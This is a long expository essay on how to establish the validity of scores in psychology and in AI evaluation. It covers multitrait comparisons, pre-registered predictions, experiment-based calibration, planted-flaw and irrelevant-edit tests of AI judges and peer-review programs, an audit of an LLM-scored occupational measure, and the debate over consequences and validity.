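An occupation is a fairly clear outcome, but most outcomes only partly reflect the construct. A student's grades depend on knowledge and diligence as well as writing. Supervisors' ratings of students' work placement reports depend partly on how much the supervisors like the students. A timed writing test depends on speed. None of these should be treated as the criterion, but if the essay scores predict all three, diligence, likability or speed alone is unlikely to explain why.

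The college can also check whether the scores predict grades in history better than grades in mathematics, as they should if they measure writing. Correlations of 0.50 with history and 0.15 with mathematics would support that interpretation, while 0.46 and 0.44 would suggest that the scores reflect general ability or hard work.

The people who judge the outcome should not know the earlier scores. In the study of clinical psychology students, the staff had seen the teammates' ratings before they gave their own. Staff and teammates agreed more than any other pair, with a correlation of 0.71 for assertiveness. Campbell and Fiske thought that seeing the ratings probably had a small effect, and that averaging several raters also raised the agreement, but they gave more weight to the comparison between teammates' ratings and self-ratings.

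If the college admits only students with high essay scores, it has no grades for the rest. The admitted students differ less in writing than the full group of applicants, so the correlation between essay scores and grades will probably be lower among them.

### Stating the prediction first

These comparisons are weaker if researchers decide what to expect after seeing the results. Suppose a new anxiety questionnaire correlates 0.30 with a depression scale. Its developer can call this convergent evidence, because anxious people are often depressed, or discriminant evidence, because anxiety and depression are different. If the developer could also have interpreted a correlation of 0.10 or 0.60 favorably, the result is no evidence for the questionnaire.

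The COSMIN panel recommends that researchers state their predictions in advance. According to Mokkink and colleagues, researchers might predict that two questionnaires about the same construct will correlate above 0.70, or that a new measure will correlate at least 0.10 more strongly with one scale than with another. The panel advises against using p-values to test these predictions. In a sample of 1,000 people, a correlation of 0.10 is statistically significant, but it would be very low for two measures of the same construct.

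Reviewers who apply COSMIN's criteria pass a measure if at least 75 per cent of the results fit the hypotheses. Shone, Gregg and Wittkowski (2025), in *Assessing the parent–infant relationship*, applied the criteria to 25 scales that clinicians use to rate how parents and babies interact. At least 18 did not pass, either because too few results fitted or because there was no hypothesis to test. For 76 per cent of the scales, only one study had examined the scale's development or validity. The 75 per cent rule is simple to apply, but it counts "the correlation will be positive" as much as a prediction that it will lie between 0.50 and 0.60, so researchers can get a measure to pass by making easy predictions.

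A prediction made in advance can also succeed for the wrong reason. Campbell and Fiske imagine a theory in which trait A is related to B but not to C. If a researcher measures A and B with questionnaires and C by observing behaviour, method variance alone could produce the predicted result.

Treating a popular scale as a gold standard causes similar trouble. Suppose 40 per cent of the variance in a popular questionnaire comes from the construct, 40 per cent from people's tendency to give answers that flatter themselves, and the rest from noise. A new measure that avoids this bias and has 80 per cent valid variance would correlate √(0.8 × 0.4), or 0.57, with the old one. A new questionnaire with the same faults would correlate 0.80. A reviewer who required at least 0.70 would accept the second questionnaire and reject the better measure.

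Mokkink and colleagues advise researchers to say exactly what the comparison scale measures, and ideally to choose one already tested in the same language and with the same kind of patient. For example, one physical activity questionnaire may be designed to measure how much energy people use, and another to measure how long they exercise. Researchers who evaluate computer-generated text often choose less carefully. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026) found that in papers from 2020 to 2025, they mostly default to the same few automatic measures and rarely match them to the quality they report on.

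### Schimmack's complaint and the replies

Schimmack thinks psychology has a validation crisis as well as its better-known replication problem. He says psychologists constantly cite Cronbach and Meehl but rarely estimate how much of the variation in a measure comes from its construct, and often offer reliability as the only evidence of validity. His example is Morris Rosenberg's 1965 self-esteem scale, which is still the most widely used. According to Schimmack, nobody has quantified its validity, so nobody knows whether it is better than its competitors.

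Schimmack reports that only about 30 to 50 per cent of the variance in rating scales is valid. In 1987, Joseph Cote and Ronald Buckley analysed many validation studies and found an average below 50 per cent, with much of the rest coming from systematic error. Schimmack wants psychologists to estimate this share for every important measure, so that better measures can replace worse ones, and thinks that a measure below 30 per cent has little practical use. In a note added in January 2025 to *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019), the blog post that became the article, he complains that most psychologists still ignore the problem.

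Michael Kane had already objected that Cronbach and Meehl's programme was too ambitious, because most areas of research lack a theory strong enough to support it. Schimmack accepts this for educational testing, but not for research whose purpose is to test theories about attitudes or personality. He adds that Cote and Buckley estimated validity with only rudimentary theories. This answers part of Kane's objection well, because Campbell and Fiske's comparisons only require researchers to say which correlations should be larger, and anyone who claims that two scales measure different things should be able to do that. It is a weaker answer when researchers have to predict how large a correlation should be.

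Schimmack's estimates also depend on the choice of methods. The agreement between mothers, fathers and teachers could partly reflect the child's reputation for being difficult, and a factor model would count that as valid variance. A figure such as 58 per cent is best read as the proportion of a measure's variance that it shares with the specific measures used for comparison.

Andrew Maul has suggested that psychology might do better without quantitative measurement. Schimmack replies that the natural sciences progressed by measuring more precisely. That is true, but it doesn't show that every attribute psychologists name can be measured more precisely. Schimmack himself expects many proposed constructs to turn out not to exist.

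The matrix can't settle the dispute over the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words or pictures into categories. Someone who sorts faster when "planes" and "fast" share a key than when "trains" and "fast" do presumably associates planes more strongly with speed. Psychologists use the test to measure attitudes that people may not report, such as implicit racial bias. In *Invalid Claims about the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, Schimmack (2021) says he modeled data from several methods and found no evidence that the test measures anything specifically implicit. The test and ordinary questionnaires could both reflect the same attitude.

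Two groups of researchers replied to Schimmack. Michelangelo Vianello and Yoav Bar-Anan questioned his statistics, according to a draft of his response on his blog, Replication Index (*Reply to Vianello, Bar-Anan, Kurdi, Ratliff, and Cunningham*, 2020). Benedek Kurdi, Kate Ratliff and William Cunningham, in *Can the implicit association test serve as a valid measure*, accepted his results but denied that they undermine the test. Schimmack complained that the two replies had little in common and that the participants did not share a definition of validity. They also needed to agree on how far implicit attitudes should differ from the ones people report. If a theory allows implicit and reported attitudes to be almost identical, a high correlation between the test and a questionnaire is no objection to the test, but it also gives little reason to think the test adds anything to the questionnaire.

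## Testing the scores on differences known in advance

Comparing two measures doesn't show which one is wrong if they disagree, or rule out a shared fault if they agree. But if researchers already know that some cases have more of the construct than others, they can check whether the scores put those cases in the right order, which is the closest psychometrics comes to calibrating a weighing scale with known weights.

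### Groups that ought to differ

The simplest way to get such cases is to find groups of people who ought to differ. Cronbach and Meehl describe how Thurstone and Chave tested a scale of attitudes towards the church by comparing church members with people who did not go to church. The two groups' scores differed. If they hadn't, it would have been hard to believe that the scale measured attitudes towards the church.

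A perfect separation would have been suspicious too, because some members go to church only to please their families, and some people who stay at home think well of it. Suppose 80 per cent of members and 25 per cent of non-churchgoers approve of the church. A scale that scored every member as approving and every non-churchgoer as disapproving would be measuring attendance, and would be wrong about 20 per cent of members and 25 per cent of non-churchgoers.

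Members and non-churchgoers presumably differ in other ways, such as age, so a scale that measured age would also separate them. Such a scale is less likely to match a predicted order of several groups. In Cronbach and Meehl's example of an anxiety test, average scores fall from patients with anxiety states to patients with reactive depression, then to normal people, then to people with psychopathic personalities. Four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, so a test unrelated to these diagnoses would have a 1 in 24 chance of producing the predicted order.

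*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* applies a similar test to its guide for scoring chatbots' emotional support. The researchers predicted how the guide would rank synthetic models built for the purpose, and 13 of their 16 predictions were correct. If each prediction independently had an even chance of being correct, at least 13 would be correct only about 1 per cent of the time. The researchers also count it in the guide's favour that the scores reproduced a known ordering of models by capability. That is less convincing, because the same study found that GPT-5 was worse than the older GPT-4.1 at holding back unwanted advice. If more capable models don't always give better support, ranking models by capability doesn't establish which ones should score higher on support.

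### Creating the difference

An experimenter can also produce a difference instead of looking for groups that already differ. Cronbach and Meehl mention Porteus, who found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain surgery but no worse on ordinary verbal tests. He concluded that the maze was the better measure of the ability to plan. This conclusion assumes that the surgery damaged planning, because maze scores would also have fallen if it had made patients clumsy with a pencil.

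Bach turns the idea into a procedure called experiment-based calibration:

1. Choose a manipulation that, by general agreement, changes the construct and doesn't change other attributes that could affect the scores.
2. Run an experiment with this manipulation, solely for the purpose of calibration, and measure the construct by at least two methods.
3. For each method, correlate the scores with the levels of the construct that the manipulation was meant to produce. The method with the higher correlation is the more accurate one.

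Bach calls this correlation retrodictive validity. It is a form of criterion validity in which the experimenter sets the criterion.

Suppose we measure how much two people know before and after a lesson, and set the intended level to 0 before and 1 after. Method A gives them scores of 2 and 3 before, and 6 and 7 after. Method B gives them 1 and 5 before, and 4 and 8 after. Both methods show an increase for each person, but the retrodictive validity is 0.97 for A and 0.60 for B, because B's before and after scores overlap.

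Much of the work on calibration concerns fear conditioning, in which people learn to expect an electric shock after a signal such as a tone. Researchers disagree about exactly what people learn and how to measure it, but they broadly agree that pairing a signal with a shock produces it, which is enough for calibration. In a few fields, researchers can also predict numerical levels. For example, the CIECAM02 formula predicts how light a surface looks from its colour and the physical light it gives off.

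Calibration is useful when ordinary psychometric statistics mislead. One of Bach's simulated measures detected learning clearly but had a test–retest reliability of 0.01. Bach also simulated skin conductance and heart rate measures that both rose with learning but depended on different bodily quirks, and the correlation between them was close to zero. A researcher looking for convergent evidence would have concluded that at least one did not measure learning, or that there were two kinds of learning. Correlating each measure with the intended levels of learning avoids this mistake.

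A method here means the whole procedure for turning observations into scores, so two ways of discarding unusually slow reaction times count as two methods. Bach suggests using calibration to choose between methods before a study starts, which would stop researchers from picking whichever one gives the result they like.

### Why the manipulation can be imperfect

No lesson teaches everyone the same amount, so people's actual levels will differ from the intended ones. Calibration can still rank the methods. Let S be the intended level, T the actual level and Y the score, all in standard units. We can write the score as

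Y = r(T,Y) × T + e

where r(T,Y) is the correlation between the score and the actual level, and e is the part of the score unrelated to the actual level. The correlation between S and Y is then r(T,Y) × r(S,T), plus the covariance between S and e. If a method's errors are unrelated to the intended level, that covariance is zero, and

r(S,Y) = r(S,T) × r(T,Y)

The term r(S,T) is the strength of the manipulation, and it is the same for every method in the experiment. If it is 0.6, a method that correlates 0.9 with the construct has a retrodictive validity of 0.54, and a method that correlates 0.7 with it has 0.42. If the strength is 0.8, the validities are 0.72 and 0.56. The better method has the higher validity both times, and the ratio between the two stays the same.

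The experimenter sees only the 0.54 and the 0.42. The better method must track the construct at 0.54 or more, because the strength of the manipulation cannot exceed 1. The other method tracks the construct 78 per cent as well (0.42/0.54 = 0.78), so it tracks it at between 0.42 and 0.78.

The ranking can fail if errors depend on the intended level. Suppose the college weakens some essays by deleting evidence, which also makes them shorter. If a method tracks the quality of the argument at only 0.7 but also gives longer essays higher scores, the deletions will lower its scores through both quality and length. If the covariance between its errors and the intended level is 0.2, its retrodictive validity is 0.42 + 0.2 = 0.62, higher than the better method's 0.54.

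*Experiment-based calibration in psychology* (Bach, 2023) gives published values of retrodictive validity for fear conditioning, from 0.20 for some ways of analysing skin conductance to 0.51 for the strength of a startled blink. Under Bach's model, unintended differences in learning and measurement error together have 24 times the variance of the intended levels when the value is 0.20, and 2.8 times when it is 0.51. The coefficient alone does not show how much of this variance comes from the measure, so a retrodictive validity of 0.20 means little until another method has been tested in the same experiment.

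### Four ways to measure fear

In *Experiment-based calibration*, Mancinelli and Bach (2026) applied the method to nine existing datasets on fear conditioning. In each experiment, one signal predicted an electric shock and another predicted no shock. They compared up to four bodily responses to the signals. The table shows how much each response differed between the two signals, expressed as Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by its standard deviation.

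| People | Skin conductance | Pupil size | Breathing | Time between heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.75 | 1.08 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| 17 | 0.77 | 0.66 | – | – |
| 20 | 0.81 | – | 0.55 | 1.26 |
| 22 | 0.74 | – | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 19 | 0.70 | – | 0.55 | 1.20 |
| 17 | 0.44 | 0.49 | – | – |
| 68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 26 | 0.40 | 0.37 | – | 0.74 |

Mancinelli and Bach conclude that the time between heartbeats is the most accurate of the four. It was more accurate than skin conductance in six of the seven experiments that recorded both, though not in the largest. They calculate that a study with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drug that halves fear learning would need 96 people per group using skin conductance but only 52 using heartbeats. At €250 a person, the 88 fewer participants would save €22,000, minus the cost of new equipment and training.

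The evidence that heartbeats are better than pupil size is much weaker. Only four experiments recorded both, and pupil size did better in three of them. Across the 114 people in those four experiments, the average *d*, weighted by sample size, is 0.57 for pupil size and 0.46 for heartbeats. Heartbeats come out ahead overall because three experiments with strong heartbeat results did not record pupil size. Mancinelli and Bach warn that this comparison has the least overlap and could change. The value for heartbeats also ranges from 0.26 to 1.26 across the experiments, so it is a mistake to compare one method's result in one experiment with another method's result in a different one.

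### Planting flaws in texts

The college can calibrate its essay marking in the same way. It could take 30 essays and prepare three versions of each: the original, one in which irrelevant sentences of the same length replace the evidence for one main claim, and one in which they replace the evidence for every main claim. Almost everyone would agree about which version argues best. Each teacher marks only one version of an essay, so no teacher can compare the versions. The college can then see whether giving an overall mark, giving separate marks under a guide, or choosing the better of two essays follows the intended order most closely.

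This can reveal faults that a whole panel shares. If teachers based their marks on the school named on the cover sheet, they would give all three versions the same mark, and their marks would change if the college swapped the cover sheets. A company could likewise remove the swearing from hateful posts and add some to harmless ones. If the moderators were reacting to swearing, they would stop labelling the hateful posts as hateful and start labelling the harmless ones that way.

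In 2026 researchers used planted flaws to test AI models that act as judges, especially programs that review scientific papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all posted after the programs' training data ended. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters, and came in three degrees of severity. For numbers, a subtle error was a mismatch in the second decimal between the abstract and the body, a clear error was a pair of swapped digits, and a blatant error was a set of percentages that added up to more than 100. The researchers also gave the programs clean copies, because a program that objected to everything would catch every error.

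The programs generally caught a larger share of the more severe errors, as they should if their reviews reflect how bad the errors are. The three strongest of the twelve programs caught between 57 and 73 per cent of the subtle errors, while two small programs trained on reviews caught under 5 per cent of even the blatant ones. For most programs, false alarms made up less than 10 per cent of the flags they raised on clean papers. Other models classified each error as caught or missed, and a person checked these classifications for only one paper.

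The same design can compare ways of using a single judge. Claude Code, an agent that can read files and run programs, caught 28.8 per cent of the errors in the astrophysics papers when its only instruction was one sentence asking for a referee's report. Detailed instructions raised this to 61.0 per cent with the same model and tools.

### Noticing a flaw without lowering the score

A judge's comments may reflect a flaw when its score does not. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) gave three Claude models of different sizes 60 recent papers to review. Each paper came in five versions: the original, one with a single wrong number in the text, one with five wrong numbers, one with the same five numbers deleted, and one without the experiments section or any tables. The models wrote a review and gave a score out of 100.

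When five numbers were wrong, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of them, while only about one in ten reviews of the original mentioned those values by coincidence. But the scores fell by less than 3.5 points. For the two smaller models, this was less than the average difference of 3.8 to 4.8 points between two reviews of the same unchanged paper by the same model. For the largest model, Opus 5.5, the fall was about one point bigger than the usual difference between two reviews.

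One could defend these scores because the researchers knew that the altered paper was worse, but not how much worse, and five wrong numbers may not ruin a paper. The scores for the papers with no evidence left are harder to defend. Opus took off about 6 points, the middle model about 2.5, and the smallest none.

*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) found something similar in marks for student-style projects. Seven model judges each marked eight copies of one submission three times. One copy was unaltered and averaged 95 per cent, and the other seven each had one planted error. The only error that lowered the mark substantially was a program that generated random numbers and presented them as earthquake data from the US Geological Survey. A headline that gave the wrong main finding made little difference to the mark. The test used only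 one submission, but a teacher who relied on these marks would have missed six of the seven errors.

Comparing texts side by side may work better. In a pilot, Nguyen and Bagci showed a judge the clean and altered papers together, and it preferred the clean one in most pairs. A college that finds its teachers' marks insensitive could ask them to compare essays before concluding that they can't tell good arguments from bad ones.

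### Edits that should change nothing

A good score must also stay the same when the construct has not changed. Cronbach and Meehl cite a distinction of this kind that Gulliksen made about coaching. Scores on a valid test of intellectual functioning should rise if coaching improves pupils' intellectual work at school, but not if it improves only their test-taking.

Researchers need both irrelevant edits and planted flaws, because either half of this requirement is easy to meet alone. A judge who calls every claim well supported will never change a verdict because of an irrelevant edit, and one who changes the verdict after every edit will catch every planted flaw.

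In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims to test how well seven model judges, mostly small ones, assess whether a claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widened what the claim covered, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more emphatic, for example by replacing "may improve" with "substantially and consistently improves". The control edits changed only the format, the tone or the order of clauses.

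Three people judged whether each edit made the claim stronger, without knowing which sentence was the edited one. They labelled 478 pairs, and any two of them agreed about 85 per cent of the time. The researchers kept 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim, but only 96 of the 190 meant to leave it unchanged. They dropped so many of the second kind mainly because of padding phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something the evidence doesn't show. After the researchers removed these phrases, the three people still disagreed about whether extra descriptive detail changes a claim, so the researchers dropped that kind of edit too.

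To compare the judges fairly, the researchers asked for graded scores and set the cut-off between verdicts themselves, so that each judge kept its verdict on at least 90 per cent of the control edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5 per cent of those edits but changed them on only 31.9 per cent of the edits that altered the claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, changing its verdict on 56.1 per cent of the altered claims, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, at 9.3 per cent. All seven judges changed their verdicts more often when an edit broadened the claim (38.3 per cent on average) than when it made the claim more emphatic (26.2 per cent). They did so least often when an edit removed a word such as "may".

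Chen and colleagues think these figures understate the judges' sensitivity. The three people may have misread some edits, and a judge might detect a small change without its verdict crossing the cut-off. But the gap between 94.5 and 31.9 per cent is large, and tests that use only irrelevant edits would have made these judges look excellent.

Some changes of verdict come from a judge's own inconsistency. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded the rules that model judges used to decide whether a text was safe, without changing their meaning. One judge, GPT-5.4-mini, changed 7 to 9 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the type of rewording. But it also changed 6.8 per cent when given the same rules again, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. For three more consistent judges, the rewording accounted for changes in 3.5 to 7.6 per cent of verdicts. A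 college that tests its teachers with swapped cover sheets should likewise find out how much their marks vary when they mark the same work again with the same cover sheet.

Many studies still lack either edits that should change the score or edits that shouldn't, or haven't checked their edits. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) automatically altered answers to make them false, but some kept their meaning. It also had no edits that preserved the facts, although earlier work had shown that adding empty sentences can raise the scores from some fact-checking programs. *LexFlip* (2026) changed French legal texts, for example by replacing *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may"). No lawyer rated the changes, though few lawyers would consider that one harmless. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) includes both kinds of edit, and the changes a judge should ignore include paraphrases and extra blank lines.

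### When the known difference is not enough

Everyone has to agree before the test that the manipulation changes the attribute. This is easy when an essay loses its evidence, and much harder for a poem. We could scramble a poem's lines and expect readers to find it less moving, but that would only show that they can tell an intact poem from a scrambled one. For two good versions of a line, we would have to ask readers which is more moving, and their answers are the judgements we wanted to test. If there is no fact about how moving a poem is, the experiment has nothing to change. But where the attribute does exist, calibration bears directly on Borsboom's definition of validity, which requires that changes in the attribute cause changes in the scores.

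Even when people agree on the direction of a difference, a judge may not be able to detect it. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) uses answers known to be right or wrong as the two ends of a quality scale. It recommends first checking that the judges can tell the two apart, because otherwise the ends of the scale mean nothing. A failure is informative when testing the judges, but it is a serious problem when using the scale to compare other answers.

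Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than natural ones. One spoiled paragraph stands out in an otherwise good essay, whereas a confused student's essay is confused throughout. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to plant 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first errors were so obvious that the models caught almost all of them, and making harder ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. Zubeldia and colleagues also warn that their errors may not match the mix that occurs naturally, and that a "subtle" mistake in mathematics may not be as hard to find as a "subtle" one in a citation.

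The results also depend on which flaws the researchers chose. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, a result or a conclusion, and the best reviewer caught 27 per cent of the errors. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, the best reviewer caught 81 per cent on the machine-learning papers. The errors, the papers and the underlying models all differed between the two studies, so these figures don't show how much better one reviewer is than the other. To compare the reviewers, somebody would have to run both on the same papers.

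Finally, this kind of calibration can show whether marks put essays in the right order, but not whether the marks themselves are correct. Retrodictive validity is a correlation, so two teachers can score equally well on it even if one always marks lower by the same amount. The experiment cannot show whose marks are right, because the college knows that it made the essay worse but not what mark the original deserved.

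## Weighing the evidence for one score and one use

Suppose the college has planted flaws in essays, measured how far its teachers agree and compared their marks with grades, and the results are mixed. To decide whether to award the scholarship on the marks, it has to find the weakest step in Kane's chain from a judgement to a decision and ask whether that step is strong enough to justify the award. Counting the encouraging findings would be a mistake, because each step has its own assumptions. Even excellent agreement between teachers doesn't support the claim that high marks identify the students who deserve the money.

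### Four judges and a language model

*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) is a good case to work through because it is open about what it did not establish. Gan, an economist, wanted to know how much of each occupation consists of producing things (execution) and how much consists of judging whether they are right (evaluation). The American occupational database O\*NET describes jobs in short statements such as "Compute payment schedules". A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 19,265 of these statements from 0 for pure evaluation to 100 for pure execution, without seeing the job titles. In the examples that illustrate the scale, entering patients' details into a record system scores 95 and deciding which grant proposals to fund scores 5. An occupation's execution share is the average score of its statements, with core tasks counting double.

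Four people then scored a random sample of 200 statements, using the same definition and without seeing the model's scores or one another's. The model's scores correlated 0.806 with the average of the four. Gan puts the reliability of that average at 0.788, which limits the correlation to √0.788, or about 0.89. Dividing 0.806 by this limit gives about 0.91, the estimated correlation with the average of infinitely many similar judges.

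The figure of 0.91 is slightly too high. Gan's reliability counts differences in strictness between judges as error, but these differences don't affect a correlation. The average correlation between two judges, 0.522, is unaffected by them. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it into a reliability of 0.81 for four judges, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.89. By the same formula, the average of three or four judges would correlate with the endless panel's average about as strongly as the model does. For each judge, Gan also compared how well that judge and the model predicted the average of the other three judges. The judges' correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.67, and the model's from 0.75 to 0.81.

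The scores are much less certain as absolute numbers. The four judges' averages over the 200 statements were 55.5, 66.3, 68.8 and 74.3, and two judges typically differed by 23.8 points on the same statement. The model's average was 1.4 points below the panel's, but this is weak evidence that the model is unbiased, because the gap depends on which judges Gan hired. With only the strictest judge, the model's scores would have seemed more than 9 points too high, and with only the most generous, more than 9 points too low.

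Gan writes that no external criterion for this construct exists. Nobody can look up how much of "Compute payment schedules" is execution, so the 0.91 describes closeness to a true score, not to a true value. If the judges and the model all relied on the first verb in each statement, the correlation would be just as high. Gan therefore calls the score "human-benchmarked" and does not treat it as ground truth.

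### From a task to the labour market

The audit supports the step from a statement to a number quite well, as long as the judges and the model respond to what the worker does and not to the wording. Gan's instructions warn the model against treating all routine work as execution, and their examples include a complicated heart operation that scores 90. But Gan did not test what happens when the verb is misleading. The most useful further test would deliberately change the wording of some statements and the work described in others. "Inspect each weld" and "Carry out an inspection of each weld" should get the same score, while "Prepare a list of the applicants" should score far higher than "Prepare a ruling on the applicants".

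Averaging statement scores to get an occupation's score relies on errors cancelling. Suppose the score for a typical statement is wrong by 12 points. If the errors are unrelated, the average of an occupation's two dozen or so statements is wrong by only about 12 / √24, or 2.4 points, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 9 points between white-collar occupations. But if the model misjudges nursing in general, its errors on nursing statements are all in the same direction and the average is still wrong by 12. Gan found a mild version of this problem: when the model scored neighbouring statements from one occupation together, its scores moved towards that occupation's average. The human audit provides little evidence about this problem because only 16 of the 180 occupations in the sample contributed more than one statement. If the judges scored every statement for thirty occupations,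 Gan could compare their averages with the model's.

Evidence about what the occupation scores mean is more mixed than the audit suggests. O\*NET separately collects people's ratings of how much each occupation involves activities such as inspecting, monitoring and checking information against standards. Among white-collar occupations, the execution share correlates −0.35 with a combination of these ratings. This is the expected direction, and Gan counts it as convergent evidence. But the execution share correlates 0.43 with an index of how routine the work is, which Gan's rubric treats as a separate quality. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, the correlation with evaluation should be the stronger of the two. The discrepancy may be partly explained by the fact that a rebuilt version of the routine index subtracts some activities that resemble evaluation, and jobs that mostly involve producing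 things may really be more routine. Asking workers how they divide their time between producing and checking would help, and would also show whether written statements reflect the working week. An occupation might have one statement about entering data and one about reviewing it, yet its members might spend four days out of five on data entry. Gan did try weighting tasks by their frequency and importance, which hardly changed the results.

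Finally, the score helps to describe which white-collar work has been growing, but the evidence does not support using it to forecast which jobs AI will remove, and Gan doesn't claim that it does. Between 2019 and 2025, a white-collar occupation with an execution share 10 points higher than another's tended to grow about 7 per cent less. After Gan controlled for differences between broad families, such as office support and health, the gap fell to about 1.4 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Execution-heavy occupations were also growing more slowly well before chatbots, in every period since 2012, and the pattern did not detectably change after 2022. O\*NET's own ratings of evaluation predicted growth better than the new score did. Data on hiring by firms whose adoption of AI was measured beforehand would be the most useful further test.

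Even if Gan hired forty judges and they agreed perfectly, the doubts about occupations and employment would be as large as they are now.

For someone who has to make a decision, a sentence naming the weakest step is more useful than one number combining all the steps. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) calculates such a number by multiplying the share of validity that survives each stage of testing an AI system. If the stages preserve 70, 80 and 75 per cent, at most 42 per cent is left. This is a good warning against averaging the three figures, which would give 75 per cent. But Caban presents the calculation as a heuristic, and could not estimate the share for the judging stage in any of the benchmarks examined. It is also unclear what it would mean for a conclusion to be 42 per cent correct.

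### Ranking, certifying and tracking

Gan's score also shows why validity has to be judged separately for each use. Errors on individual statements matter little for comparing broad groups of occupations, if they cancel out. But a company that let AI do any task the model classed as execution, and kept the rest for its staff, would need the score to be right about each task. When Gan sorted the statements into evaluation, mixed and execution, the model and the judges' average put 24.5 per cent of them into different classes. That may be tolerable in a study of the whole economy, but the company's decisions would be doubtful for about one task in four.

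Scores can also drift between runs, which is a problem for anyone tracking change over time. When Gan rescored a sample of the same statements months later, individual scores moved by 6.5 points on average, and the overall average shifted by 2.1 points. Someone who scored an old list of tasks last year and a new one today could mistake this drift for a change in the nature of work. Scoring both lists in one run would largely avoid the problem. An overall shift like this would not show up in the 0.996 correlation between Gan's scores for the old and new versions of O\*NET.

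The same thing happens with judgements of quality. Suppose 80 per cent of chatbot A's replies are acceptable and 70 per cent of chatbot B's. A model judge passes 95 per cent of acceptable replies and 60 per cent of unacceptable ones. A's pass rate is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60, or 88 per cent, and B's is 84.5 per cent. With a few thousand replies from each, the judge will reliably rank A first. But it would be a poor choice for checking single replies before a customer sees them, because it passes 60 per cent of the unacceptable ones.

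Even the ranking depends on the judge having the same error rates for both chatbots. If B's bad replies are unusually polite and the judge passes 90 per cent of them, B's pass rate rises to 93.5 per cent and the ranking reverses. A company that wants to rank the chatbots should estimate the judge's error rates separately for each one. A company that wants to certify replies should estimate how many bad ones the judge passes and how much harm each does.

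A score can also rank people well and be useless for tracking how they change. A depression questionnaire that asks questions such as "Have you ever felt too low to go to work?" may separate people with a history of severe depression from everyone else. Its test–retest reliability will be excellent because the answers hardly ever change, but this also means that a patient who recovers will get the same score as before. Panzeri and colleagues ask clinical researchers to make four commitments, one of which is to measure change as well as consistency. To meet it, a clinic would have to show that scores fall in patients who have improved according to other evidence and stay the same in those who haven't.

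### Whether consequences belong to validity

An accurate score can still do harm. Suppose a government notices that execution-heavy occupations are growing slowly and steers school-leavers away from them. Those occupations may then shrink faster, and some people will miss careers that would have suited them. Theorists disagree about whether such effects are relevant to the score's validity.

For Messick, the consequences of using a score can count against its validity, because his definition of validity covers actions as well as conclusions. He wanted people to trace a bad outcome to its source, and counted it against validity only if it arose because the score missed part of the construct or was affected by something outside it.

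W. James Popham, an American specialist in educational testing, agreed that people who develop and use tests should look into the consequences. But in 1997 he argued that they should not call this validity, because the word would then cover both whether a conclusion drawn from a score is accurate and whether acting on it is good policy. Borsboom's definition is even narrower, since validity then depends only on whether the attribute exists and causes the scores. For example, a test for an incurable disease might cause great distress, but the distress would be no reason to doubt the result.

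The 2014 *Standards* stay close to Messick. Suppose two groups of applicants pass a hiring test at different rates. The difference counts against the test's interpretation if the test demands sophisticated reading for a job that needs hardly any, but not if the groups differ in a skill that the job needs. If applicants resent a personality test as an invasion of privacy, an employer may reasonably drop it even though it predicts performance as well as before.

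Another of the book's examples shows how much of the dispute is about the label. A school district gives young children a readiness test and keeps low scorers out of kindergarten. The scores may correctly predict who would struggle there. If the district also claims that its policy is best for the children, it needs different evidence, because low scorers might gain the most from attending. Popham could call the policy's effect on the children a policy question and Messick could call it a validity question, but both would want it investigated.

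Keeping the two questions apart is useful because a district told only that the readiness test is "invalid" doesn't know whether to rewrite the test or change its admissions policy. But the separation can leave nobody responsible for the consequences, if the developer regards them as the district's business and the district assumes that a "valid" test has already passed that check. Naming the person who will look into the consequences seems more important than settling the definition of validity.

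### What researchers leave out

Most published work stops long before this point. Flake, Pek and Hehman (2017), in *Construct Validation in Social and Personality Research*, examined how 35 articles from the 2014 volume of a leading journal, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, reported on their measures. The articles used 301 different multi-question scales. They reported reliability, nearly always Cronbach's alpha, as the only statistical evidence for 205 of these scales, and no statistical evidence for another 55.

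Alpha is popular partly because it needs no new data, but researchers used it for things it cannot do. In 18 of the 22 cases where they combined several measures into one, their only justification was alpha, which does not prove that the parts belong together. Many articles compared cultures, age groups or other groups, but only one tested whether the questions worked the same way in each group.

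Flake and colleagues read only the Method sections, so they will have missed some evidence reported elsewhere. Authors cited an earlier source for 177 of the 301 scales, and some of those sources presumably contain proper validation. But authors had modified about a fifth of the scales they cited, and evidence for the original may not apply to the modified version.

The habit extends beyond one journal. *Unpacking mathematical gender stereotypes* found evidence of reliability for 23 of the 42 instruments in its field, mostly Cronbach's alpha or something similar, and none for the other 19. In *An Extensive Knowledge Mapping Review of Measurement and Validity in Language Assessment*, about 55 per cent of 342 papers from general journals reported reliability. Only about 7 per cent compared scores with a criterion, 5 per cent investigated the construct, and 24 papers looked at how people used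 the scores.

Studies of AI agents, language models that take actions such as booking flights, often lack even agreement statistics. Caban found no chance-corrected measure of agreement in 26 of 55 papers. The sample deliberately included known kinds of failure, so the share of such papers in the whole field may be lower.

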